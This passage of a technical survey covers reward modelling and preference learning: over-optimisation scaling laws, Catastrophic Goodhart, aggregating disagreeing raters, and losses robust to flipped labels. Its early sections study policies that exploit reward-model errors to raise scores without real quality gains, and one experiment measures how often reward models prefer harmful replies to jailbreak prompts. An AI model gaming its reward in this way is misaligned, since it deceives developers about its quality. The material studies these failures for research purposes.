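where a and b are positive constants for a given reward model. With best-of-n selection, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and disappears at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. With reinforcement learning, the formula puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain disappears when the KL divergence is about seven times its value at the peak. The researchers chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

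Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing. Larger policies gained less from training and didn't over-optimise more. A KL penalty in reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping earlier. It didn't raise the gold score a policy could reach at a given KL divergence, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

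The gold model's labels contained no random errors, so the decline came from the smaller models' imperfect imitation of it. The gold score represents raters' judgements. If raters share a preference for confidence, the gold score includes a bonus for it, and even a perfect copy of the gold model would score the wrong medical answer higher. More labels and larger reward models reduce the over-optimisation that comes from imperfect imitation, but they don't correct mistakes that raters share.

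DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting the training objective for length changed the results at each KL divergence but didn't remove the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Length may be only one of several features that the policies exploit.

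Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy should move for a given amount of data. They assume that the true scores of possible outputs are normally distributed, with standard deviation s. The best of n random outputs then scores about s√(2 log n) above average. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, so the data can't identify anything better than the best of those. A KL limit of D allows about as much selection as picking the best of exp(D) outputs. Putting the two limits together, they prove that

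gain ≤ s · √(2 · min(D, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The useful KL divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If every output is relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data's limit on the gain by just 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the best gain depends on M, using a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models trained on its labels. For the smallest of these, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. The pattern held when random error reversed about a third of the labels. They didn't test labels with a shared bias, and their theory assumes that raters' choices depend only on true scores.

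### Can a KL penalty protect the policy?

If a reward model's errors were normally distributed and unrelated to quality, true quality would keep rising with the reward model's score, but more slowly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that the gold score declined, so such errors can't be the whole explanation. Either the errors had some other distribution or they were related to quality.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a KL penalty helps depends on the tail of the error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the starting model's outputs have an average score of zero, and the policy learns to produce outputs scoring above some high value t with probability 1/t. This raises the average score by about one point, whatever t is. The table shows how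 much KL divergence this requires.

| Starting chance of a score above t | Cost at t = 1,000 | Cost at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 0.013 | 0.00003 |
| exp(−t) (light tail) | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Normal distribution (light tail) | 500 | 500,000 |

With a heavy tail, the policy can raise its average score by the same amount with less and less KL divergence from the starting model, by producing rarer and more extreme outputs. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy can then reach any average score, however high, while staying within any KL limit, however small. If the extreme scores are errors and true quality is light-tailed, such a policy can be no better than the starting model. The paper's title describes this failure as catastrophic and refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

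They also prove that weakening the penalty raises the policy's true quality without limit if the errors and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit.

Current reward models seem to have light-tailed errors, which is the safer case. Kwa and colleagues examined two of these models, scoring 16,000 texts written by a language model and tens of thousands of random strings. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the researchers warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

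The theorem shows that bad policies exist within the KL limit, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think training with an ordinary KL penalty would more likely move the policy far from the starting model, where true quality might still rise. A developer can rule out the problem by capping each output's score, as IPO in effect does. Capping only the average score doesn't work, because once the average is near the cap, the policy does best by reducing its KL divergence and relying on rare outputs with extreme scores.

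A more serious objection to the reassuring result is that it assumes errors are independent of quality, and errors that raters share rarely are. In the medical example, the error is only one point, far from a heavy tail, but it favours the wrong answer. As an extreme case, suppose true quality V is normally distributed and raters' error is always −2V. Both are light-tailed, but the reward model learns V − 2V = −V, so weakening the penalty makes the policy worse without limit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of quality, and that seemingly reasonable ways to relax the assumption often fail.

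## What if raters disagree because they want different things?

Suppose two goldfish poems differ only in the last verse, where poem A jokes about the goldfish's death and poem B doesn't. Of the people who might ask for such a poem, 60% enjoy A one point more. The other 40% want a poem to read to a small child, and for them A is ten points worse. Averaged over everyone, A is 3.4 points worse than B.

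If no rater errs, A wins 60% of comparisons. If all raters follow the logistic curve with k = 1, A wins only 44%, because raters in the majority care so little that they pick the poem they like less 27% of the time, while the parents almost never do. The table shows the effect on a policy that starts out equally likely to write either poem, with β = 0.1.

| Raters | A wins | Trained policy writes A |
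|---|---|---|
| Never err | 60% | 98% |
| k = 2 | 53% | 76% |
| k = 1 | 44% | 8% |
| k = 0.5 | 38% | under 1% |

More accurate raters make this policy worse on average, because the frequency of mistakes indicates the size of a gap. Without mistakes, every vote counts the same whether the gap is large or small.

Noise is a crude measure of how strong a preference is, though. If A were a hundred points worse for the parents instead of ten, it would still win 44% of comparisons. If A were 1.6 points worse for them, it would be slightly worse than B on average but still win 51%. Strong feelings and careful reading also reduce noise in the same way, because the answers depend only on the product of k and the gap. Pooling therefore gives extra weight to careful raters as well as to people with a lot at stake.

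### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's answer but isn't given to the reward model, such as who she is or which instructions she followed. They proved that when there is hidden context, standard reward learning ranks outputs by their Borda count (named after an old voting rule), which is an output's average win rate against the others. The result assumes that raters compare every pair equally often, and it follows from the balance of upward and downward pushes on each score described earlier.

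Their three-output example has raters who never err:

| Output | Value to 60% of raters | Value to 30% | Value to 10% | Average value | Win rate against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 25% |

A has the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But the reward model gives B the highest score, because B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C only 60% of the time. If the developer had left C out, A would have come first.

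Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that each rater in effect contributes an output's rank among the alternatives, not how much she values it. A would get the same score if the 60% valued it at 3.5 instead of 10. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot advises students on college applications, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which greatly harms the students who need it.

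The Borda count ranks outputs in the same order as the average does if raters' differences from the average are independent and equally spread for every output. The two orders can differ when some outputs divide people more than others do.

Voting theorists have long known that people can gain by voting dishonestly under the Borda count. In the example, the 60% who like A best could claim to prefer C to B. B would then beat C only 30% of the time, B's average win rate would fall to 35%, and A would come first. A would still come first if only one in five of them lied.

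No method can always recover raters' average values from error-free comparisons. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half of the raters and −1 to the rest, so B is better on average. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so A is better on average. In both populations, half of the raters choose A and half choose B, so their answers are indistinguishable. If the raters instead made errors according to the logistic curve with k = 1, B would win 61% of comparisons in the first population and 39% in the second.

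### Learning a distribution of scores

A developer can at least find out where raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that gives each output a distribution of scores instead of one number. In the simpler version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the loss when a rater chooses A over B is

−log Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

This is Thurstone's model with a separate spread for each output. A second version assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores. The spread represents differences between answers, not uncertainty from having too few of them, so more data doesn't shrink it to zero.

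They tested both versions on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The prompts tended to reveal which standard applied, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the other standard. They then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful reply to a safe one on 187 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

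| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten-score distribution, both, judged by its mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten-score distribution, both, judged by its 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each reply by the low end of its distribution, which penalises replies that score well on one standard and badly on the other. Learning a distribution didn't help by itself. The distributions also showed that the labels mixed two standards. In the simpler version, differences between replies explained 53% of the variation in scores with both kinds of label, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone.

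The researchers did not train a policy on these scores, and a language model supplied half the labels. Using the 1st percentile also gives a small group of objectors almost a veto. That is sensible for jailbreaks, but on a political question it would favour whichever answer offends nobody.

### How much average satisfaction can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the damage from pooling by what they call distortion. This is the highest average utility any policy could have achieved, divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case. They assume that every user values each output between 0 and 1 and follows her own logistic curve, with the same k for all. If each user answers one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

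(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

even with unlimited users. For large k, this is about k/2.

| k | Accuracy between utilities of 1 and 0 | Unavoidable distortion | Upper limit for standard RLHF, without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5 | 25 |

Their proof uses a population in which a few people love one output and everyone else mildly prefers all the others. With k = 5, let 2.5% of users value output A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 97.5% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Every pair of outputs then splits the answers evenly, so the data can't be used to distinguish A from the others, even though A's average utility is 2.5 times that of any other output. This happens because the logistic curve is steepest at zero, so the minority's preference, though 100 times as strong, moves a person's probability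 of choosing A only 39 times as far from 50%.

Collecting several answers from each user could in principle reveal the minority, since the same people would keep choosing A. But the limit still applies to any method that gives little probability to an output that loses to all the others. Both standard RLHF and the game-based method described below do this.

Standard RLHF can do much worse when a KL limit keeps the policy near its starting point. The following numbers fit Gölz and colleagues' construction, again with k = 5:

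| Output | Value to 97% of users | Value to 3% | Average | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 3.2% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | – |

Users prefer A to B in 71% of direct comparisons. But if nearly all the data consist of comparisons with C, the reward model fits those and ranks B above A. If the starting model also almost never writes C, the KL limit restricts the policy to A and B, and training moves it to B, which is worth less than a sixth as much as A on average. In constructions of this kind, the loss grows exponentially with k. If the developer can also choose which outputs appear together, the loss has no upper limit.

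These are worst cases for a single prompt, and results for real populations may be much better. The exponential loss also requires the compared outputs to differ greatly from what the starting model writes, whereas developers usually compare the model's own outputs. Gölz and colleagues don't know how badly standard RLHF can do in that case, only that its distortion can be at least about k when the KL limit doesn't bind.

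### Should the majority's favourite win?

Average utility isn't the only standard for combining people's wishes. Social choice theorists, who study voting, judge a rule by axioms such as these:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers A to B, A ranks above B.
- **Majority consistency:** an output that more than half of voters rank first comes first.
- **Condorcet consistency:** an output that beats every other output by a majority comes first.
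- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule returns that ranking.

When all raters judge all pairs, standard reward learning satisfies only the first of the four conditions. It violates the other three in the three-output example, because B gets the highest score even though 60% of raters rank A first and a majority prefers A to each of the other outputs.

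In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works well in practice if it fails such basic tests. They answer that developers usually pay for only one judgement per pair. If exactly one rater judges each pair, an output that beats all the others has the most wins, so it gets the highest score. They prove that reward learning then satisfies Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency. They describe this as a largely incidental result of keeping costs down.

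The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds, because the "majority" on each pair is now one person. Suppose a developer asks one randomly chosen rater about each pair in the three-output example. A beats both others with a probability of 36%, and so does B. C does so 4% of the time, and in the remaining 24% no output beats both others. Reward learning returns the winner in the data, but that winner is as likely to be B as A. A real reward model also learns from many similar prompts at once, which pools different people's answers again, so the result should be close to the Borda count.

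Xiao and colleagues recommend that developers who collect several answers per pair replace them with a single majority verdict before training. The reward model then ranks outputs by how many others they beat. This is the Copeland rule, and it satisfies all four axioms if every rater has ranked all the outputs. In the three-output example, A comes first. But a majority verdict discards the size of the majority, and with it any information about how strongly people feel. If raters made no errors, the Copeland rule would rank the goldfish poem first, though it upsets 40% of its readers. Gölz and colleagues note that, when voters never err, the Borda count and every Condorcet-consistent rule can have infinite distortion. The axioms set a standard of fairness that doesn't protect average satisfaction.

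Xiao and colleagues also question whether a model should give all the probability to any single winner. They suggest that if three of five people prefer one reply and two prefer another, the model should write the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. Standard RLHF matches these shares if the KL penalty's weight, β, is 1 and the starting model writes both replies equally often. With a smaller β, the model writes the majority's reply more than 60% of the time.

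### Preferences that form a circle

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three poems A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. No set of scores can reproduce it, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three poems the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

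Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that scores can match the majority on every pair if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle. They also prove that a cycle somewhere among the outputs becomes almost certain as the number of outputs grows. Their model has at least three raters who each draw a ranking at random, and in its simplest form all rankings are equally likely. In that form, the probability of a cycle is only 5.6% when three raters rank three outputs. Real rankings are also far from random when one output is a good poem and another is gibberish.

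Most published measurements are of language models acting as judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that when judging long answers to questions, GPT-4o produced cycles in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that a small Llama 3 model gave inconsistent triples 10.8% of the time when judging two public datasets.

Rates of this size can arise without cyclic preferences. A judge who tosses a coin for every pair produces a cycle in 25% of triples. One who follows Bradley–Terry exactly, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, produces a cycle in 13%. To show that a cycle is real, a researcher would have to repeat each comparison and find a stable majority on all three pairs. Even a stable cycle may come from a mixture of consistent preferences. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), a language model's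 pooled answers can form cycles because the model draws on several orderings that are each consistent.

Cycles also appear when the standard changes from pair to pair. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built datasets of 216 to 363 cycles from UltraFeedback by, for example, comparing A with B on honesty and B with C on helpfulness. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters choosing between language models, and found a cycle in 51 of 57 subjects. It searched every set of three measures for any cycle, so it was likely to find one. Neither result shows how often people's comparisons form cycles, which remains largely unmeasured.

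### Comparison as a game

A developer can train on cyclic preferences by replacing scores with a game. Two players each propose an output, and a rater picks one. The player whose output she picks gains a point, and the other loses one. The same model can play both sides, and training makes it more likely to propose outputs that win.

The solution is the game's equilibrium, a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time on average. If preferences come from scores, this policy writes the highest-scoring output. For the two-to-one cycle above, it writes each poem a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each output it writes is also defensible in a weak sense, because no alternative does better than it against everything an opponent might plausibly offer.

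Lopsided cycles have less obvious solutions. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time, the equilibrium policy produces C two-thirds of the time and A and B one-sixth of the time each. C is common because it is the only output that beats A. The Borda count would instead rank A first.

In 2023, Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this idea into Nash learning from human feedback, a method for training language models. As Liu and colleagues describe it, a preference model takes two outputs together and estimates the probability that a rater would choose the first. Two language models then play the game against each other, with the preference model in place of the rater. A KL penalty or limit keeps both near the starting model.

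Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, whichever pairs the developer compares and however tight the KL limit. The equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every policy within the limit, including the one with the highest average utility. Because the logistic curve lies between two straight lines, winning half the time limits how far a policy's average utility can fall below its opponent's. With k = 5, it is at least 39% of the opponent's. Irrelevant alternatives also no longer affect the result. In the three-output example, the equilibrium policy always writes A, whether or not C is available.

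The guarantee protects minorities less than the term "mixed policy" suggests. Liu and colleagues prove that, as the KL penalty goes to zero, the equilibrium mixes outputs only if no single output beats all the others. An output that beats every rival by 51% to 49% gets all the probability. With error-free raters, a policy trained by Nash learning therefore writes the dark goldfish poem every time, as it would under the Copeland rule. Nash learning also doesn't protect against mistakes that raters share, since a policy that sounds confident wins the game if raters like confidence.

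Giving up scores has practical drawbacks too. A reward model can rank 64 outputs with 64 evaluations, but comparing every pair takes 2,016. Training may also not converge, because simple updates in a game like rock-paper-scissors can circle the equilibrium without reaching it.

### Different outputs for different people

All of these methods produce one policy for everyone. If the chatbot were told which users were reading to a child, it could give them poem B and everyone else poem A. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which two equally common types of user each value a different one of two outputs at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed mixture of the outputs has an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that is given each user's type can achieve 1.

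Their method extends Nash learning to groups that a developer names in advance and can recognise from a user's settings or history. Groups may overlap, so a user can be both a parent and a teacher. With enough data, the method achieves Gölz and colleagues' optimal distortion within every group at once, and comes close to a distortion of 1 in groups whose members share a favourite output. Each user still answers only one comparison. For a given accuracy, the total number of comparisons needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but covering a group half the size doubles that total.

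Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. They measured satisfaction using ratings kept out of training. In the worst-served group, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Choosing among four coffees is much easier than choosing among all possible replies to a prompt, and the method can't help people whose group the developer didn't think to name.

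## Can training correct for mistaken comparisons?

Training can largely correct for random errors if the developer knows how often they occur, though it still takes more data than training on error-free labels would. Mistakes that raters share are much harder to correct, because in the data they look the same as real preferences.

### Repeat answers or new pairs?

The simplest correction is to ask several raters about each pair and take the majority answer. If three raters err independently and each is right 75% of the time, all three are right on 42% of pairs and exactly two are right on another 42%, so the majority is right 84% of the time. With five raters, it is right 90% of the time. But if all the raters get the same quarter of pairs wrong, the majority is right only 75% of the time, no matter how many raters there are.

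A unanimous verdict from the three independent raters is right 96% of the time, but a 2–1 verdict is right only 75% of the time, the same as a single rater's, because two opposing votes cancel out. A developer who keeps only the majority verdict can't tell which verdicts were unanimous.

Three answers about one pair cost as much as one answer about each of three pairs. Under the earlier rule for flipped labels, a label with error rate ε is worth (1 − 2ε)² of a perfect label. A single answer from these raters is worth 0.25, and a majority verdict from three answers is worth 0.47. A budget of 3,000 answers is therefore worth 750 perfect labels if each answer covers a new pair, and 473 if the developer collects 1,000 majority verdicts. New pairs are the better use of the budget at any accuracy, because a majority verdict uses three answers but is worth at most 2.25 single answers. This calculation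 assumes that the reward model can combine evidence from similar pairs.

Asking several raters about the same comparison makes more sense when suitable prompts are scarce, or for test data, where a wrong label distorts the measurement. Using the majority answer also widens the gaps between fitted scores. If 73% of raters would choose one poem over another, a majority of three chooses it 82% of the time, so the gap between the poems' scores rises from 1 to 1.5. β then has to rise too, as it does with more careful raters.

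### When the flip rate is known

Suppose a developer knows that a fifth of her labels are the wrong way round. Let ℓ(w, l) be the usual loss, −log σ(r_w − r_l), for a recorded winner w and loser l, and let ℓ(l, w) be the loss if the label were reversed. Label smoothing mixes the two:

(1 − ε)ℓ(w, l) + εℓ(l, w)

With ε = 0.2, each answer counts as 80% of a vote for the recorded winner and 20% of a vote for the other output. This stops the fitted gap from growing without limit when answers are unanimous. The version for DPO is called cDPO.

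Label smoothing makes the reward model less confident, but it doesn't undo the flips. On average, it has the same effect as flipping another fifth of the labels. In the earlier example of two poems, the flips cut the better poem's win rate from 90% to 74%, and smoothing lowers the reward model's estimate further, to 64%.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it:

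[(1 − ε)ℓ(w, l) − εℓ(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

To see why this works, suppose the rater chose A over B. The dataset records her choice correctly with probability 1 − ε and reverses it with probability ε. Averaging the new loss over these two cases gives ℓ(A, B) a weight of

[(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε) = 1

and ℓ(B, A) a weight of

[−(1 − ε)ε + ε(1 − ε)] / (1 − 2ε) = 0

The average therefore equals the loss on the clean label. With ε = 0.2, the formula's two weights are 1.33 and −0.33.

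The table shows what each loss would learn from unlimited answers about the pair of poems above, where the true flip rate is 20%.

| Loss | Assumed flip rate | Fitted win rate | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 74% | 1.05 |
| Label smoothing | 20% | 64% | 0.6 |
| Robust DPO's loss | 10% | 80% | 1.4 |
| Robust DPO's loss | 20% | 90% | 2.2 |
| Robust DPO's loss | 25% | 98% | 3.9 |
| Robust DPO's loss | 30% | 100% | infinite |

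Overestimating the flip rate is riskier than underestimating it. An underestimate leaves some of the damage from flipped labels uncorrected, but an overestimate of ten percentage points makes training treat a 90% preference as certain.

Even with the right flip rate, the correction makes training noisier. Reversing one label changes the gradient with respect to the score gap by 1/(1 − 2ε), compared with 1 under the standard loss. For ε = 0.2 this is 1.67, so the variance from the labels is 2.8 times as large. At this flip rate, a close pair also needs 2.8 times as many labels as it would without flips, so the correction restores the size of the gap but doesn't recover the lost information.

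In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments, robust DPO did significantly better than both DPO and cDPO, including when GPT-4 judged the outputs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They left open how robust DPO compares with other remedies, such as reversing labels that look wrong.

### Building flips into the prediction

A developer can also keep the usual loss and change the probability that the model assigns to each recorded answer:

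P(w recorded as the winner) = (1 − ε)σ(r_w − r_l) + εσ(r_l − r_w)

With ε = 5%, this is the same as Christiano and colleagues' curve with a 10% lapse rate. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same loss, apart from a constant, for both reward models and DPO.

With unlimited data and the right flip rate, this loss also recovers the 90% win rate. It differs from robust DPO in how it treats a single surprising label. The next table gives the push from one label when the model predicts a gap of 5 and ε is 0.2. A negative number means the label narrows the gap between the recorded winner and loser.

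| Loss | Answer agrees with the prediction | Answer contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.007 | 0.99 |
| Label smoothing | −0.19 | 0.79 |
| Robust DPO's loss | 0.34 | 1.33 |
| Flips built into the prediction | 0.005 | 0.02 |

Robust DPO relies on large updates in opposite directions cancelling out over many labels. Most pairs have only one label, so the updates have to cancel across similar pairs. Building the chance of a flipped label into the prediction avoids this because, like the lapse term, it gives very surprising answers little influence. But if the model is confidently wrong, correct answers will also have little influence.

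Wang and colleagues tested their DPO version, called UDPO, on Anthropic's helpfulness data and on summaries of Reddit posts. They flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels, and GPT-5 compared the trained models' outputs with those of the starting model. These are the average win rates over both datasets and all three flip rates:

| Method | Llama, 3 billion parameters | Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
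| DPO | 71.4% | 65.9% |
| cDPO | 70.7% | 63.6% |
| IPO | 81.8% | 72.0% |
| Robust DPO | 84.7% | 74.5% |
| Dr. DPO, another robust variant | 85.3% | 76.6% |
| UDPO | 85.9% | 79.4% |

UDPO's lead over the best alternative is much smaller than its lead over DPO. Some of its gain over DPO may also have little to do with wrong labels. With no added flips, the Llama model's win rate on summaries was 72.2% with DPO, 86.3% with UDPO and 86.5% with IPO, which does not estimate the flip rate. UDPO and IPO may both help mainly by preventing the model from fitting individual answers too closely.

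Wang and colleagues say a developer doesn't need to know the exact flip rate, because their method still finds the best solution if she overestimates it. Their proof assumes that, without flips, people would always choose the better output, which makes the best solution an infinite gap between the two outputs' scores. Overestimating the flip rate still leads to that gap, which is a drawback when raters' tastes differ, as they may for two poems about goldfish. If 60% of raters prefer one poem and every label is correct, assuming a flip rate of 40% makes the model treat the preference as unanimous.

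### Estimating error from the data

Flipping-aware DPO, a method from Xu and colleagues, estimates a flip probability for each pair, so the developer doesn't have to supply a flip rate. It uses these estimates in the formula above, and training alternates between updating the policy and updating the estimates. Pairs with an estimated flip probability of 50% have no effect, and above 50% the method reverses the label. The method first trains the flip estimator on the policy's early judgements, because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels.

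In one test, Xu and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback and trained a 1-billion-parameter model. On clean test pairs, flipping-aware DPO gave the better output the higher implicit score 70.8% of the time, compared with 51.9% for DPO and 47.7% for robust DPO, which assumes that flips are uniform. The improvement in writing was smaller. The model trained with flipping-aware DPO beat the starting model 69.8% of the time, compared with 64.4% for DPO. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate rose from 56.1% to 68.5%.

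Xu and colleagues simulated mistakes by flipping every pair whose calculated flip probability was above 80%. They calculated that probability with the same kind of formula they used to detect flips, which gave the detector a consistent pattern to find. Without added flips, the 1-billion-parameter model trained with their method had a win rate of 66.9% on UltraFeedback, almost the same as the 67.0% with DPO. The experiments therefore don't show that the method can find people's real mistakes.

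If raters judge some of the same pairs, a developer can estimate each rater's accuracy from how often they agree. Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. If the pairs are equally hard and errors are independent, two raters with accuracies p and q agree with probability

½ · (1 + (2p − 1)(2q − 1))

Solving the three equations gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. But 10%, 20% and 30% fit equally well, with every preference reversed. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) notes this ambiguity in models with a separate reliability for each rater. Developers usually resolve it by assuming that most raters do better than chance.

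*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates raters' error rates and the true preferences together. It weights the votes by each rater's estimated accuracy to find the probable preference for each pair, then uses these preferences to update the accuracy estimates, and repeats. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) assigns a reliability to each comparison rather than to each rater.

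Estimates of rater reliability based on agreement can be badly wrong when raters share a bias. If most raters favour confident answers, a careful rater who checks the facts will often disagree with them. The method will then give her a low reliability score and reduce her influence.

### Filtering out doubtful pairs

A developer can also discard the comparisons most likely to be wrong. Gao and colleagues tested this in their earlier experiments. They calculated the quality gap in each pair with the reward model that served as their standard of quality, converted the gap into a confidence with the logistic curve, and dropped every pair whose confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold to 80%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.4, removed more than half of the data.

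Filtering out close pairs gave better policies when errors came from the logistic or Gaussian raters, at every error rate and on both tasks. Those raters err mostly on close pairs, so the remaining data has a lower error rate. Filtering didn't help with uniform flips, which are just as common among the remaining pairs. A threshold of 99% left too little data and worsened the results for all three kinds of error.

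Stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its data, was no substitute. A larger KL penalty sometimes increased the harm. Gao and colleagues also tried more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and this clearly hurt performance.

The filter used the same reward model that defined the right answers, and a developer wouldn't have that model. They would have to estimate confidence with a model trained on the noisy comparisons. If that model has learned to score confident answers too highly, the filter may discard the pairs that could correct the error.

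Inconsistencies between comparisons can sometimes reveal wrong answers. Under Bradley–Terry, 15 scores determine the win rates of all 105 possible pairs of 15 outputs, so a few badly wrong win rates are inconsistent with the rest. In *CURATRON*, Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula (2024) split the table of the win rates' log-odds into a part that fits this structure and a small number of exceptions. They tested the method on 15 replies to a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii, using win rates generated from GPT-4 Turbo's ranking. After they removed 10% of the win rates and corrupted another 10%, the method recovered the original ranking.

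The method's guarantee for incomplete data requires the number of answers per pair to grow with the fourth power of the number of outputs, but developers usually collect only one answer per pair. The method also can't detect a bias that raises the score of every confident output by the same amount, because the win rates still fit a set of scores, even though those scores are wrong.

### Strength and response time

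A rater can give more information by saying how much better an output is. The developer can then subtract a margin m from the score difference in the loss:

−log σ(r_w − r_l − m)

If "much better" is given a larger margin than "slightly better", the reward model has to score the winner further above the loser before the loss becomes small. The choice of margins is somewhat arbitrary, though, and raters may use different labels for the same difference in quality.

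People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response time can indicate how strong a preference is without an extra question. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses response times to learn preferences from fewer choices.

A common model of response time is drift diffusion, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a limit. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets the limits at +½ for one output and −½ for the other. The evidence starts at zero and drifts at an average rate equal to the quality gap Δ. The probability of choosing the better output is then exactly σ(Δ), as in Bradley–Terry. Evidence that drifts at rate Δ will on average have moved Δ times the average response time when the person decides. The average end point is also P − ½, where P is the probability of choosing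 the better output, so

Δ = (P − ½) / average response time

Raters choose the better output 99.3% of the time when the gap between the two outputs is 5, and 99.995% of the time when it is 10. A few dozen answers would probably be unanimous in both cases, but the average response time falls by half, from 0.099 to 0.050 in the model's units. Response times can therefore show how large a gap is when the choices alone put no upper limit on it.

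Response times are harder to use for text, because raters may spend most of the time reading. Two long explanations of tax law take longer to compare than two short poems, even if the choice between the explanations is easy. A rater may also answer quickly because she is careless. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proposes a loss that is robust to small errors in the model of response time, but this robustness doesn't extend to treating reading time as a sign of doubt. Strength ratings and response times also wouldn't expose a bias that raters share, since raters who like confident answers may choose them quickly and rate them as much better.

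### Modelling what raters know

Raters are more likely to misjudge a medical claim than the rhymes in a poem. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well a rater's answer is likely to match her true preferences, given her knowledge and judgement. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods did.

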